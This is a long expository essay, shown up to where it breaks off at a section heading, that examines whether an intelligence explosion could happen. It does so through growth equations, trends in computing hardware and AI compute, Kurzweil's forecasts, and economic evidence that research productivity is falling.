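# Whether technological progress can keep growing exponentially, and what an intelligence explosion would require

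## What is claimed, and the kinds of growth it could mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, and above all machine intelligence, advances so fast that it causes a break in human history. People who expect one usually start from the long run of exponential growth in computing. Most also expect an intelligence explosion, in which machines become able to design better machines, each generation improves the next, and machine intelligence quickly rises far above the human level. Some writers also expect mind uploading, the copying of a person's mind to a computer, either as a step towards an explosion or as a result of one. Sceptics answer that fast growth tends to flatten out, and that discoveries get harder to make as they accumulate.

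The argument for an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's best-known line is that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, but he added a condition that some later quotations omit, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it fairly probable that, if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect at all, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

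Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and made his own. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He knew that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The superhuman mind might be a computer, but Vinge also allowed for a large network that "wakes up", people very closely joined with their machines, and biologically improved humans.

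### Three claims under one name

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technological progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge remarks that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, without the superhuman minds that Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. So the two men used the word for different things, and the confusion has grown since.

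Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted uses of the word "singularity" into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. The accelerating-change school holds that technology speeds up its own development, so each century brings more change than the last. Its bolder members think technological progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Ray Kurzweil, who proposed the law of accelerating returns, is the best known of them.

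The event-horizon school is Vinge's, and its name borrows from the boundary around a black hole, past which no outside observer can see. Its claim concerns prediction. Once minds smarter than ours shape events, we can no longer foresee them, just as nobody could say where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing at Deep Blue's level. (The comparison is weaker than it looks. A poor player can't predict the moves but can predict, with some confidence, who will win.)

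Good's intelligence-explosion school bases its whole claim on a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence also speeds up the arrival of the next one.

Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of these claims support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, to the year 2099, but also expects smarter-than-human machines well before then. The strong event-horizon claim implies that this forecast is worthless, because people can't predict what superhuman minds would do, whereas the strong explosion claim implies that it is far too slow, because those minds would take over chip design and work at machine speed. The claims also need different evidence. A chart of computer performance is decent support for accelerating change up to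 now, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop of self-improvement exists or would form.

### A quantity, its growth, and a break

David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the singularity hypothesis, puts it in testable form in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A singularity hypothesis is the claim that some specified quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad took this structure from *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), in which Eden, Moor and colleagues asked advocates and opponents to write down exactly what they meant and found acceleration and discontinuity in every account. Eden later added superintelligence as a third common element in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016).

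Authors disagree most about which quantity is growing. Eden and colleagues list computations per second per dollar, the growth rate of the economy, total output of goods and services, and the flow of energy through a system. The American historian Henry Adams used coal consumption in 1904, and formulas he developed over the next few years put the great break at about 2025. Thorstad focuses on the general intelligence of machines, which Good's argument requires and which is the hardest of these quantities to measure. Speed is not an adequate substitute for intelligence. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

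The break also needs a size. According to Thorstad, most advocates imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, and two of them set the minimum at a hundred to a thousand times the human level. A thousandfold rise, or about ten doublings, is therefore a reasonable yardstick. Some people accept the growth but not the break. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence but thinks the step would matter no more on a cosmic scale than earlier jumps in complexity.

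### How the shape of growth decides the matter

Good's argument has a gap, because endless improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion. If every machine designs a better one, but the improvements run 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, intelligence rises forever but never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. Whether better machines lead to an explosion depends on how large each improvement is and how long it takes to make.

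One equation covers most of the possibilities:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I^{p}$$

Here *I* is the level of intelligence, or whatever quantity the author has chosen, and *dI/dt* is the speed at which it rises. The constant *k* sets the general pace, and the exponent *p* measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. With *p* = 0 there is no feedback and growth is linear, so *I* gains the same amount every year. With *p* = 1 growth is exponential, because doubling the level doubles the speed and the percentage gain per year stays constant.

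Other values of *p* change how long each doubling takes. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2, at 2<sup>*p*</sup> times the speed, so each doubling takes 2/2<sup>*p*</sup> times as long as the one before. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before and percentage growth slows down. If *p* is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For example, doublings that take a year, then six months, then three months, and so on, never take more than two years in total. The formula then reaches infinity on a definite date, which is called hyperbolic growth.

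The table compares five cases, all with a first doubling that takes one year.

| *p* | Kind of growth | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | 999 years | never |
| 0.5 | slower than exponential | 1.41 | about 74 years | never |
| 1 | exponential | 1 | about 10 years | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 0.93 | about 7.4 years | about 15 years |
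| 2 | hyperbolic | 0.5 | just under 2 years | 2 years |

A small change in *p* around 1 barely affects the first few doublings but greatly changes the long-run outcome. This fits the economic literature, where Sandberg (2009) concluded in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

That conclusion may rely too heavily on the equation, though, because the equation assumes that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, an AI system has to finish its work on a successor, and the successor has to be trained, before the successor can contribute. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this generation time as a separate variable and shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each round takes at least a month, for example,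 at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements make a finite total. Growth can still be faster than exponential, since each round may multiply the level by more than the last. In any case, no physical quantity reaches infinity, so the date in the last column of the table is best read as the date by which the formula must have stopped being true.

"Accelerating" is also ambiguous. Thorstad separates absolute growth, the number of units gained per year, from relative growth, the percentage gained per year. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be very slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, while with a doubling every two years it takes about twenty. Both are exponential and differ only in *k*. Twenty years is fast by historical standards, but most people wouldn't call it an explosion, and Thorstad notes that most authors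 therefore assume faster-than-exponential growth.

Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a measure grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, even though the machines and their abilities are the same. Intelligence has no known natural unit, so a claim that it grows exponentially means little unless its author specifies the scale. A claim that it becomes infinite at a finite date depends less on the scale, because the logarithm also becomes infinite on that date.

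### Why a curve that looks exponential may not be

Logistic growth follows a slightly different equation, with a ceiling *C*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k\,I\left(1 - \frac{I}{C}\right)$$

When *I* is small compared with *C*, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As *I* approaches *C*, the bracket falls towards zero and growth slows to a stop. The result is an S-shaped curve.

Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve, starting at one ten-thousandth of its ceiling and doubling every two years at first. After ten years it has grown about 32-fold and is 0.3% below a true exponential, a gap too small to detect in real data. After twenty years it has grown more than 900-fold, and the gap is still only 9%, equivalent to progress running three or four months late. After thirty years the exponential is at more than three times the ceiling, while the logistic curve is at 77% of it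 and its percentage growth rate has fallen to less than a quarter of the early rate. A forecaster could therefore have learned very little about the third decade from excellent data on the first two, even though those data covered an almost thousandfold rise.

World population is the standard warning against extrapolating accelerating growth. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model fitted the record with a hyperbola that became infinite in 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Theodore Modis, a contributor to the volume by Eden and colleagues, thinks that technological progress that appears to accelerate always levels off eventually too.

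Growth may eventually level off, but that doesn't by itself rule out a singularity. Nobody can tell from early data on a logistic curve that a ceiling exists, or how high it is. If machine intelligence levelled off at ten thousand times the human level, its growth would still follow an S-curve, but the consequences for people would be much the same as if it had never slowed. The important question is whether growth slows before or after machines pass the human level, and answering it requires looking at the causes of the growth.

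### What an explosion would require

Good's argument, spelled out, rests on four premises. Each one corresponds to something in the equations.

1. AI systems can do AI research. As long as people do it all, progress depends on the number and talent of the researchers, and machine intelligence doesn't belong on the right-hand side of the equation. Vinge saw that this could fail. In his picture of a world without a singularity, engineers cannot automate the ever more complex work of designing hardware, performance levels off in the early 2000s, and nothing ever wakes up.
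2. The returns to that research do not fall too fast. Better AI has to find improvements about as quickly as the remaining improvements get harder to find. This balance fixes *p*. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander, in a debate that Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, summarised, doubted that it would hold, since more intelligence might bring less and less extra ability to design intelligence.
3. No bottleneck binds. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the other inputs become, and chips are an obvious candidate. Much depends here on which loop an author has in mind. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes a loop through software alone, where the main delay is the training of new models, from wider loops that also take in chip design and then chip production, where somebody has to build factories. If the software loop is too weak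 to sustain itself, a wider one might still manage it.
4. There is enough physical room. The ceiling *C* has to lie far above the human level, or the loop will run out of things to improve while the machines are still recognisably our peers.

All four have to hold at the same time, and throughout the growth. A loop that works for two doublings and then stalls gives a fourfold rise, which would be remarkable but short of what Good described.

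Exponential growth is not on the list because it is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for an explosion. Computing could improve by a fixed percentage every year for another half-century with human engineers doing all the work, and there would be no loop and no sudden departure from the human level. An explosion could also happen while percentage growth slows. In the table's row for *p* = 0.5, every doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took a week instead of a year, the thousandfold rise would be complete in 74 weeks, even though percentage growth slowed throughout.

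## How exponential growth in computing has been measured and explained

"Moore's law" is now the usual name for the overall exponential growth in computing that singularity writers take as their starting point. Gordon Moore's claim was narrower. In a 1965 article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. His law covers only the number of components on a chip, not speed, energy use or cost. For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because all four improved together.

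### Four trends that have come apart

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion. The count doubled 25 times in 51 years, or about once every two years, which closely matches Moore's law. But about six of those doublings came from larger chips, since the H100 has about 68 times the area of the 1971 chip. Transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.7 years.

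Smaller transistors also used to bring extra speed without extra heat, and Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses is proportional to *C V*<sup>2</sup>*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (roughly, the charge needed to switch it), *V* the voltage and *f* the number of switches per second. If every length and the voltage are divided by *k*, capacitance falls by a factor of *k*, the transistor can switch *k* times as often, and its power falls by a factor of *k*<sup>2</sup>. But *k*<sup>2</sup> times as many transistors fit into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre (the power density) stays the same.

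Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. With voltage fixed, power per transistor stays constant, so halving a transistor's area doubles the heat per square millimetre. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds, which have stayed at a few gigahertz since, and used the extra transistors to add processor cores that work in parallel. This helped AI a great deal, because the arithmetic inside a neural network splits easily into parallel pieces, but it did little for software that has to run its steps in order.

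Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2011 that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per kilowatt-hour, had doubled about every 1.6 years since 1946. Koomey's later work put the doubling time since 2000 at more than two and a half years, a slowdown one would expect after Dennard scaling ended.

For an economic argument, the most relevant measure is calculations per dollar. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus traced it back to clerks working by hand. He found that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. He also found that growth became much faster around the Second World War, so one exponential curve doesn't fit the whole record.

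For AI chips, which now matter most, the best figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* puts growth in raw performance per chip at about 60% a year since 2015. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips rose more slowly, by 40% a year, according to its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Performance per dollar has doubled only about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. A decade at these rates multiplies performance per chip by 110, performance per joule by 29 and performance per dollar by 16. Even if these rates hold, ten-year extrapolations of "computing power" can therefore differ sevenfold depending on the measure used.

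Part of the gain came from AI developers learning to work with less precise numbers, and it can't be repeated. Halving the precision roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, a gain of up to eightfold, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil treats Moore's law as the latest stage of a longer exponential trend in computing. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted calculations per second per thousand dollars for machines built since about 1900. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors and integrated circuits. By his figures, the doubling time fell from three years in the first half of the century to one year at its end. He argues that each technology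 follows an S-curve and levels off, but that engineers turn to a successor with a higher ceiling as it nears its limit, so a series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth.

Why should successors keep coming? Kurzweil's answer is that progress feeds on itself, and an appendix to the essay turns this into equations. Computing power is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power. Together these give

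$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,W$$

which is the case *p* = 1 of the general growth equation, plain exponential growth. He then lets spending on computing grow exponentially too, at a rate *b*:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = c\,e^{bt}\,W$$

Now the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. That extra acceleration comes entirely from the money, which the model takes as given.

The equations assume that a given percentage rise in knowledge always speeds up discovery by the same percentage, and this is the assumption most in need of evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call it a knife-edge case. They note that the measured effect in semiconductors is far weaker, and that steady growth there has needed ever more research.

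The explanation based on stacked S-curves has a similar gap. Suppose each technology improves a hundredfold before it levels off. If a successor is ready every 13 years, computing doubles every two years on average, but if successors start to arrive every 26 years, it doubles only every four years. Exponential growth therefore depends on successors arriving on time, and the evidence that they do is a handful of past cases. The years since 2005 partly support Kurzweil, since parallel chips took over when clock speeds stalled. But those chips are still silicon integrated circuits, whereas he expected three-dimensional molecular computing to come next.

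#### The milestone charts and Modis's objections

Kurzweil extends the law to the whole history of life. His charts plot milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with time before the present on one axis and time until the next milestone on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall near a straight line, with the gaps between milestones getting shorter towards the present.

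One objection is that people remember recent events in finer detail. Milestones placed a billion years ago, a hundred million, ten million and so on down to ten years form a straight line on these axes, with gaps that shrink to nothing at the present day. A chart drawn in 1800 would show the same pattern ending in 1800. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, made this objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). Kurzweil had tried to rule out bias in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by plotting fifteen lists of milestones from different compilers, which do show the same pattern. Using several lists guards against the quirks of any one compiler but not against a bias they all share, and they were all looking back from roughly the same date.

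Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, had compiled some of these data himself. In a 2002 paper he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to thirteen sets of milestones, preferred the logistic, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked. His 2012 chapter *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* added that if the exponential pattern were right, 2025 alone should bring more milestones than the entire twentieth century. That year has passed, and a reasonable list is very unlikely to rank it above the century that produced antibiotics, nuclear weapons, the discovery of the double helix and the computer. This seems to be stronger evidence than any curve fit, but it counts only against the milestone charts, not the computing trends.

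Modis also argued that once growth visibly departs from an exponential, only about a factor of ten remains. This matches the logistic equation, in which the percentage by which the curve has fallen below the exponential is almost exactly the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. A 10% shortfall therefore means that growth has reached a tenth of its ceiling and can still increase tenfold. But the rule applies only once a shortfall has appeared, and only if the growth is logistic. Modis himself thought the number of Internet users had stopped rising for the time being, but it has since more than doubled.

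Kurzweil replies that such objections apply to individual technologies but not to a series of technologies in which each replaces the last. He accepts that every method of computing saturates and that physics sets a final limit, but he puts that limit very far above present machines. The disagreement is therefore about whether new methods will keep arriving, which cannot be determined from either man's curves.

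#### His dated predictions

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts have come due:

| Published | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A computer beats the world chess champion by about 2000 | Correct: Deep Blue won in 1997 |
| 1999 | By 2009, people produce most text by speaking to computers | Wrong: they still typed |
| 1999 | By 2019, $1,000 buys 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, his estimate for a human brain | Missed by a factor of a few hundred to about two thousand, depending on numerical precision |
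| 1999 | By 2029, machines pass the Turing test (conversation that judges can't tell from a person's) | Not yet due |
| 2005 | The singularity arrives in 2045 | Not yet due |

The missed hardware forecast matters because the law should work best for hardware. Between 1999 and 2019, doubling every year would give a millionfold rise, while doubling every two years would give a thousandfold rise. That thousandfold difference is about the size of the forecast's error. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) still keeps the forecast dates of 2029 and 2045.

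In 2010, Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely or essentially correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions independently, and they judged roughly half of those for 2009 correct and only about a quarter of those for 2019. Many of the forecasts are vague enough to allow both scores. The record is better than chance, but it is a poor reason to trust his forecast for 2045.

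### Improvement with time or with production

Moore's and Kurzweil's charts plot improvement against time, which leaves open what causes it. An older law uses total production instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design, and that later writers applied his idea more widely.

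With *t* for time and *x* for the total number of units ever produced, the two laws for the cost *c* are:

$$\text{Moore: } c = c_0\,e^{-mt} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright: } c = a\,x^{-w}$$

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls Wright's law and Moore's law "not necessarily incompatible". If cumulative production grows exponentially, *x* = *x*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, then Wright's law becomes *c* = *a x*<sub>0</sub><sup>−*w*</sup>*e*<sup>−*wgt*</sup>. This is Moore's law with *m* = *wg*, so a technology can follow both laws when its cumulative production grows exponentially.

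Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted six proposed formulas to the early part of each record and compared the forecasts with the later data. *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a paper on how technologies evolve, quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best and Moore's was "not far behind". The two laws performed similarly because production in the sample tended to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also tested both laws and found that their forecast errors were usually similar in direction and size.

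Moore's law and Wright's law give different predictions only when production stops growing at a steady rate. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and annual output levels off after growing by 25% a year. Moore's law predicts that cost will keep falling at the old pace, to 12% of its starting level after thirty years. Wright's law predicts a slower decline, to 52%, because the next three doublings of cumulative production take four and a half, nine and eighteen years.

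Wartime production is close to an experiment on what lowers costs, because armies order aircraft and tanks whether or not they have become cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) examines American production in the Second World War and attributes about half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to the passage of time. If the same is true of AI chips, which is far from certain because the products are so different, their improvement would slow but not stop if sales levelled off.

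Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled Moore's law as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. They checked the model against 53 technologies. In its simplest version, a forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* years of data has an error variance of *K*<sup>2</sup>(*τ* + *τ*<sup>2</sup>/*m*), where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the trend. With ten years of data and yearly shocks of 15%, a typical error at twenty years is a factor of three in either direction, which is tolerable for a technology expected to improve a thousandfold. But the model assumes that the trend doesn't change, so its error estimates don't account for a break like the one in 2005.

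### Better chips and more money

AI computing has grown much faster than any of the hardware laws would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. It later found that growth from 2024 onward was 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

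These figures measure sales, though people often quote them for the world's total stock of AI chips. Sales and stock grow at the same rate only while growth is steady. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a 2.6-fold rise in compute capacity over a recent twelve months, so the stock seems to have kept close to the sales trend in that period.

The computing power bought in a year equals the money spent multiplied by the performance each dollar buys, so the growth splits into two parts. Epoch AI publishes quarterly spending in constant 2025 dollars, which adds up to about $39 billion for 2023, $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025. It also finds that chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those of 2023, and that the 2025 purchases improved on 2024 by 91%. Since growth factors multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to count doublings:

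| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 3.1× (1.6 doublings) | 1.6× (0.7) | 5.0× (2.3) |
| Performance per dollar | 1.23× (0.3) | 1.91× (0.9) | 2.35× (1.2) |
| Computing power bought | 3.8× (1.9) | 3.1× (1.6) | 11.8× (3.6) |
| Share due to spending | 85% | 43% | 65% |

Over the two years, about two thirds of the growth came from buyers spending more and one third from better chips. (Data for some smaller makers begin only in 2024, so the first column slightly overstates the rise in spending.) The split varies widely from year to year because chips improve in jumps. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the previous generation. Epoch fits a trend of 49% a year to the whole period, a doubling every 1.7 years, but three years of data with only one big change of generation are weak evidence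 for any long-run rate.

Spending accounts for even more of the growth in the biggest training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Compute per dollar has therefore risen about 43% a year, close to the figure for chips. Measured in doublings, higher spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in compute. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. If runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

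Costs can't rise 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost more than the world's entire annual output in under ten years. If budgets stayed flat, the computing power bought each year would grow only as fast as chips improved. A thousandfold increase, which takes about six to eight years at the growth rates seen since 2022, would then take 17 years if performance per dollar kept doubling every 1.7 years, and 25 at the slower long-run pace. Even that pace depends on rising research budgets. Thorstad notes that Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only while the labour and capital devoted to chip research increased enormously.

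## Why steady growth has needed ever more research effort

By 2014, it took about eighteen times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. The figure comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their accounting has one line:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{effective number of researchers}$$

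This is true by definition, because they calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. This ratio can't explain why growth slows, but it shows whether research effort has risen while growth held steady. To count researchers, they divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers in the same year. If such workers earn $100,000, a budget of $1 billion counts as 10,000 researchers, whether the money goes on salaries or equipment.

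### Chips, crops and medicine

Transistor counts on chips kept growing at the same rate while research effort rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its old level, halving about every ten years. Each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

Total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't account for, is the measure of progress for the whole American economy. Its growth has roughly halved since the 1930s while research effort has risen 23-fold, so research productivity has halved about every 13 years. This could happen even if ideas weren't getting harder to find, because a growing economy makes more kinds of product, and if research spreads over all of them, the effort behind each one might not have risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products, where research effort can't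 be spread over a growing number of products.

Crops show much the same pattern as chips. American yields of corn and soybeans have grown fairly steadily since the 1960s, but research on better seed for them rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. Thorstad cites an older finding that in developed countries as a group, agricultural research spending rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in yields per acre dropped by 15%.

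Research productivity has fallen less steadily in medicine. Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease, then divided them by the number of clinical trials or scientific papers on it. For cancer, each published trial was associated with about eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, but little more than one in 2006. The same measure had been rising before the mid-1980s, so research productivity can improve for a decade or so even in a field where it later falls a lot.

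New drugs are the most extreme case. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. It fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

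Not all of that decline happened because ideas got harder to find. One of the causes they give is stricter regulation, which raises the cost of getting any drug approved, however easy it was to discover. Another is that a new drug has to improve on the drugs doctors already have. They also blame companies' shift to screening compounds against a single molecular target, when nobody understood the diseases well enough to know which targets mattered. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell says that the tools of drug research were improving about as fast as computer chips over the same period, and DNA sequencing faster. So the tools for some steps of research can improve enormously while the research as a whole becomes less productive, which is a reason to doubt that cheap machine intelligence would speed up every field.

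### The Jones equation

Charles Jones had worked out the theory in 1995. The leading model of the time, Paul Romer's of 1990, implied that a fixed number of researchers produces a constant percentage growth rate and that more researchers produce a higher one. Jones objected that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown about fivefold since 1950 and growth had not sped up. His own equation is more general:

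$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

*A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers, and *k* a constant that sets the pace.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the progress made in a year. If it is 0.5, doubling the number raises progress by only 41%, because some researchers duplicate others' work.

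The exponent 1 − *β* measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If *β* is 0, a fixed research force can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. Romer makes this assumption, as does Kurzweil in his first equation. If *β* is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, but not enough for a fixed research force to sustain that rate. If *β* is above 1, past discoveries hinder the search, so even a gain of the same absolute size takes more work than before.

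Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

$$g_A = \frac{k\,L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

For this to stay constant while *A* rises, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. A quantity that grows at rate *g* has an *n*th power that grows at rate *ng*, so the condition is *λg<sub>L</sub>* = *βg<sub>A</sub>*, or

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_L$$

As long as *β* is above zero, steady exponential growth in technology requires exponential growth in research effort. If effort stops growing, technology can't keep growing at any constant rate above zero.

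The ratio *λ/β* is the returns to research, *r*: the number of times technology doubles when cumulative effort doubles. (When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at that rate too.) In the chip figures, effort doubled 4.2 times while the transistor count doubled 21.5 times, so *r* is about 5. For the whole economy, the estimate from the same paper is 0.32. Research productivity halved at similar rates in the two cases, every ten years for chips and every 13 for the economy, but chips improved much more in the time it took to halve. A sharp fall in research productivity therefore doesn't show how bad the returns are, though most popular uses of the finding mention only the fall.

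Now suppose the chip industry had frozen its research effort at the 1971 level. With *L* constant, the equation has an exact solution:

$$A(t) = A_0\,(1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

where *g*<sub>0</sub> is the starting growth rate, 0.35 a year for a two-year doubling. Taking *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.19, which fit the figures above, gives:

| Years after 1971 | Rise in transistor count, with effort growing as it did | Rise with effort frozen | Doubling time by then, with effort frozen |
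|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32-fold | 14-fold | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 1,000-fold | 80-fold | 4.7 years |
| 43 | 3 million-fold | 1,100-fold | 7.8 years |

The frozen industry's best chip of 2014 would have been about as good as the real industry's chips of 1991, and the gap would still be widening, even though progress never stops in this example and 1,100-fold is a large improvement. The exact numbers depend on *λ*, but these data determine only the ratio *λ/β*. With *λ* = 0.5 and the same ratio, the frozen industry would have achieved about a 10,000-fold improvement by 2014.

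### Why research gets harder, and for whom

The simplest explanation is that people find the easy ideas first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught quickly and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. AI researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the supply of ideas. A cleverer researcher may find ideas that nobody could find before, but will also use up the easy ones sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates for software and AI algorithms put the exponent 1 − *β* below 1. The best reply is Kurzweil's, that new technologies open new fields with easy ideas of their own. As with his S-curves, the strength of this reply depends on how often that happens.

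A different explanation is the burden of knowledge, which the economist Benjamin Jones proposed in the 2000s. Before people can add to a field, they have to learn what is already known, and that takes longer as the field grows. They can respond by studying for longer or by specialising, and specialists need bigger teams. Jones found in patent records that inventors were getting older before their first patent, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams.

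This burden comes largely from how people learn, and AI researchers would escape most of it. Every new scientist spends twenty-odd years in education, and the knowledge is lost when the scientist dies. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as there are chips for, each starting with everything the model learned. One model can also know several fields well enough to do some of the work that would otherwise require a team of specialists. Some knowledge was never written down, such as how to get a particular experiment to work, and models would have to learn it in the laboratory as people do.

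Duplication is the reason for putting *λ* below 1, and AI researchers could duplicate either less or more work than human ones. Several laboratories often pursue the same result, and only the first to reach it adds anything. Copies of one model could share results instantly and divide the work between them, which human rivals rarely do. But a million copies would probably produce similar ideas, so they may waste more effort on the same wrong ones than a million different people would. Ten researchers working in parallel may also duplicate each other's work, which one researcher thinking ten times as fast would not, so *λ* could be higher for a faster workforce than for a larger one.

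We can't tell from the older data how much of the decline comes from each cause. The historical values of *β* are too pessimistic for machines if the burden of knowledge caused most of the decline, but they apply to machines too if depletion was the main cause.

### Disputes over the finding

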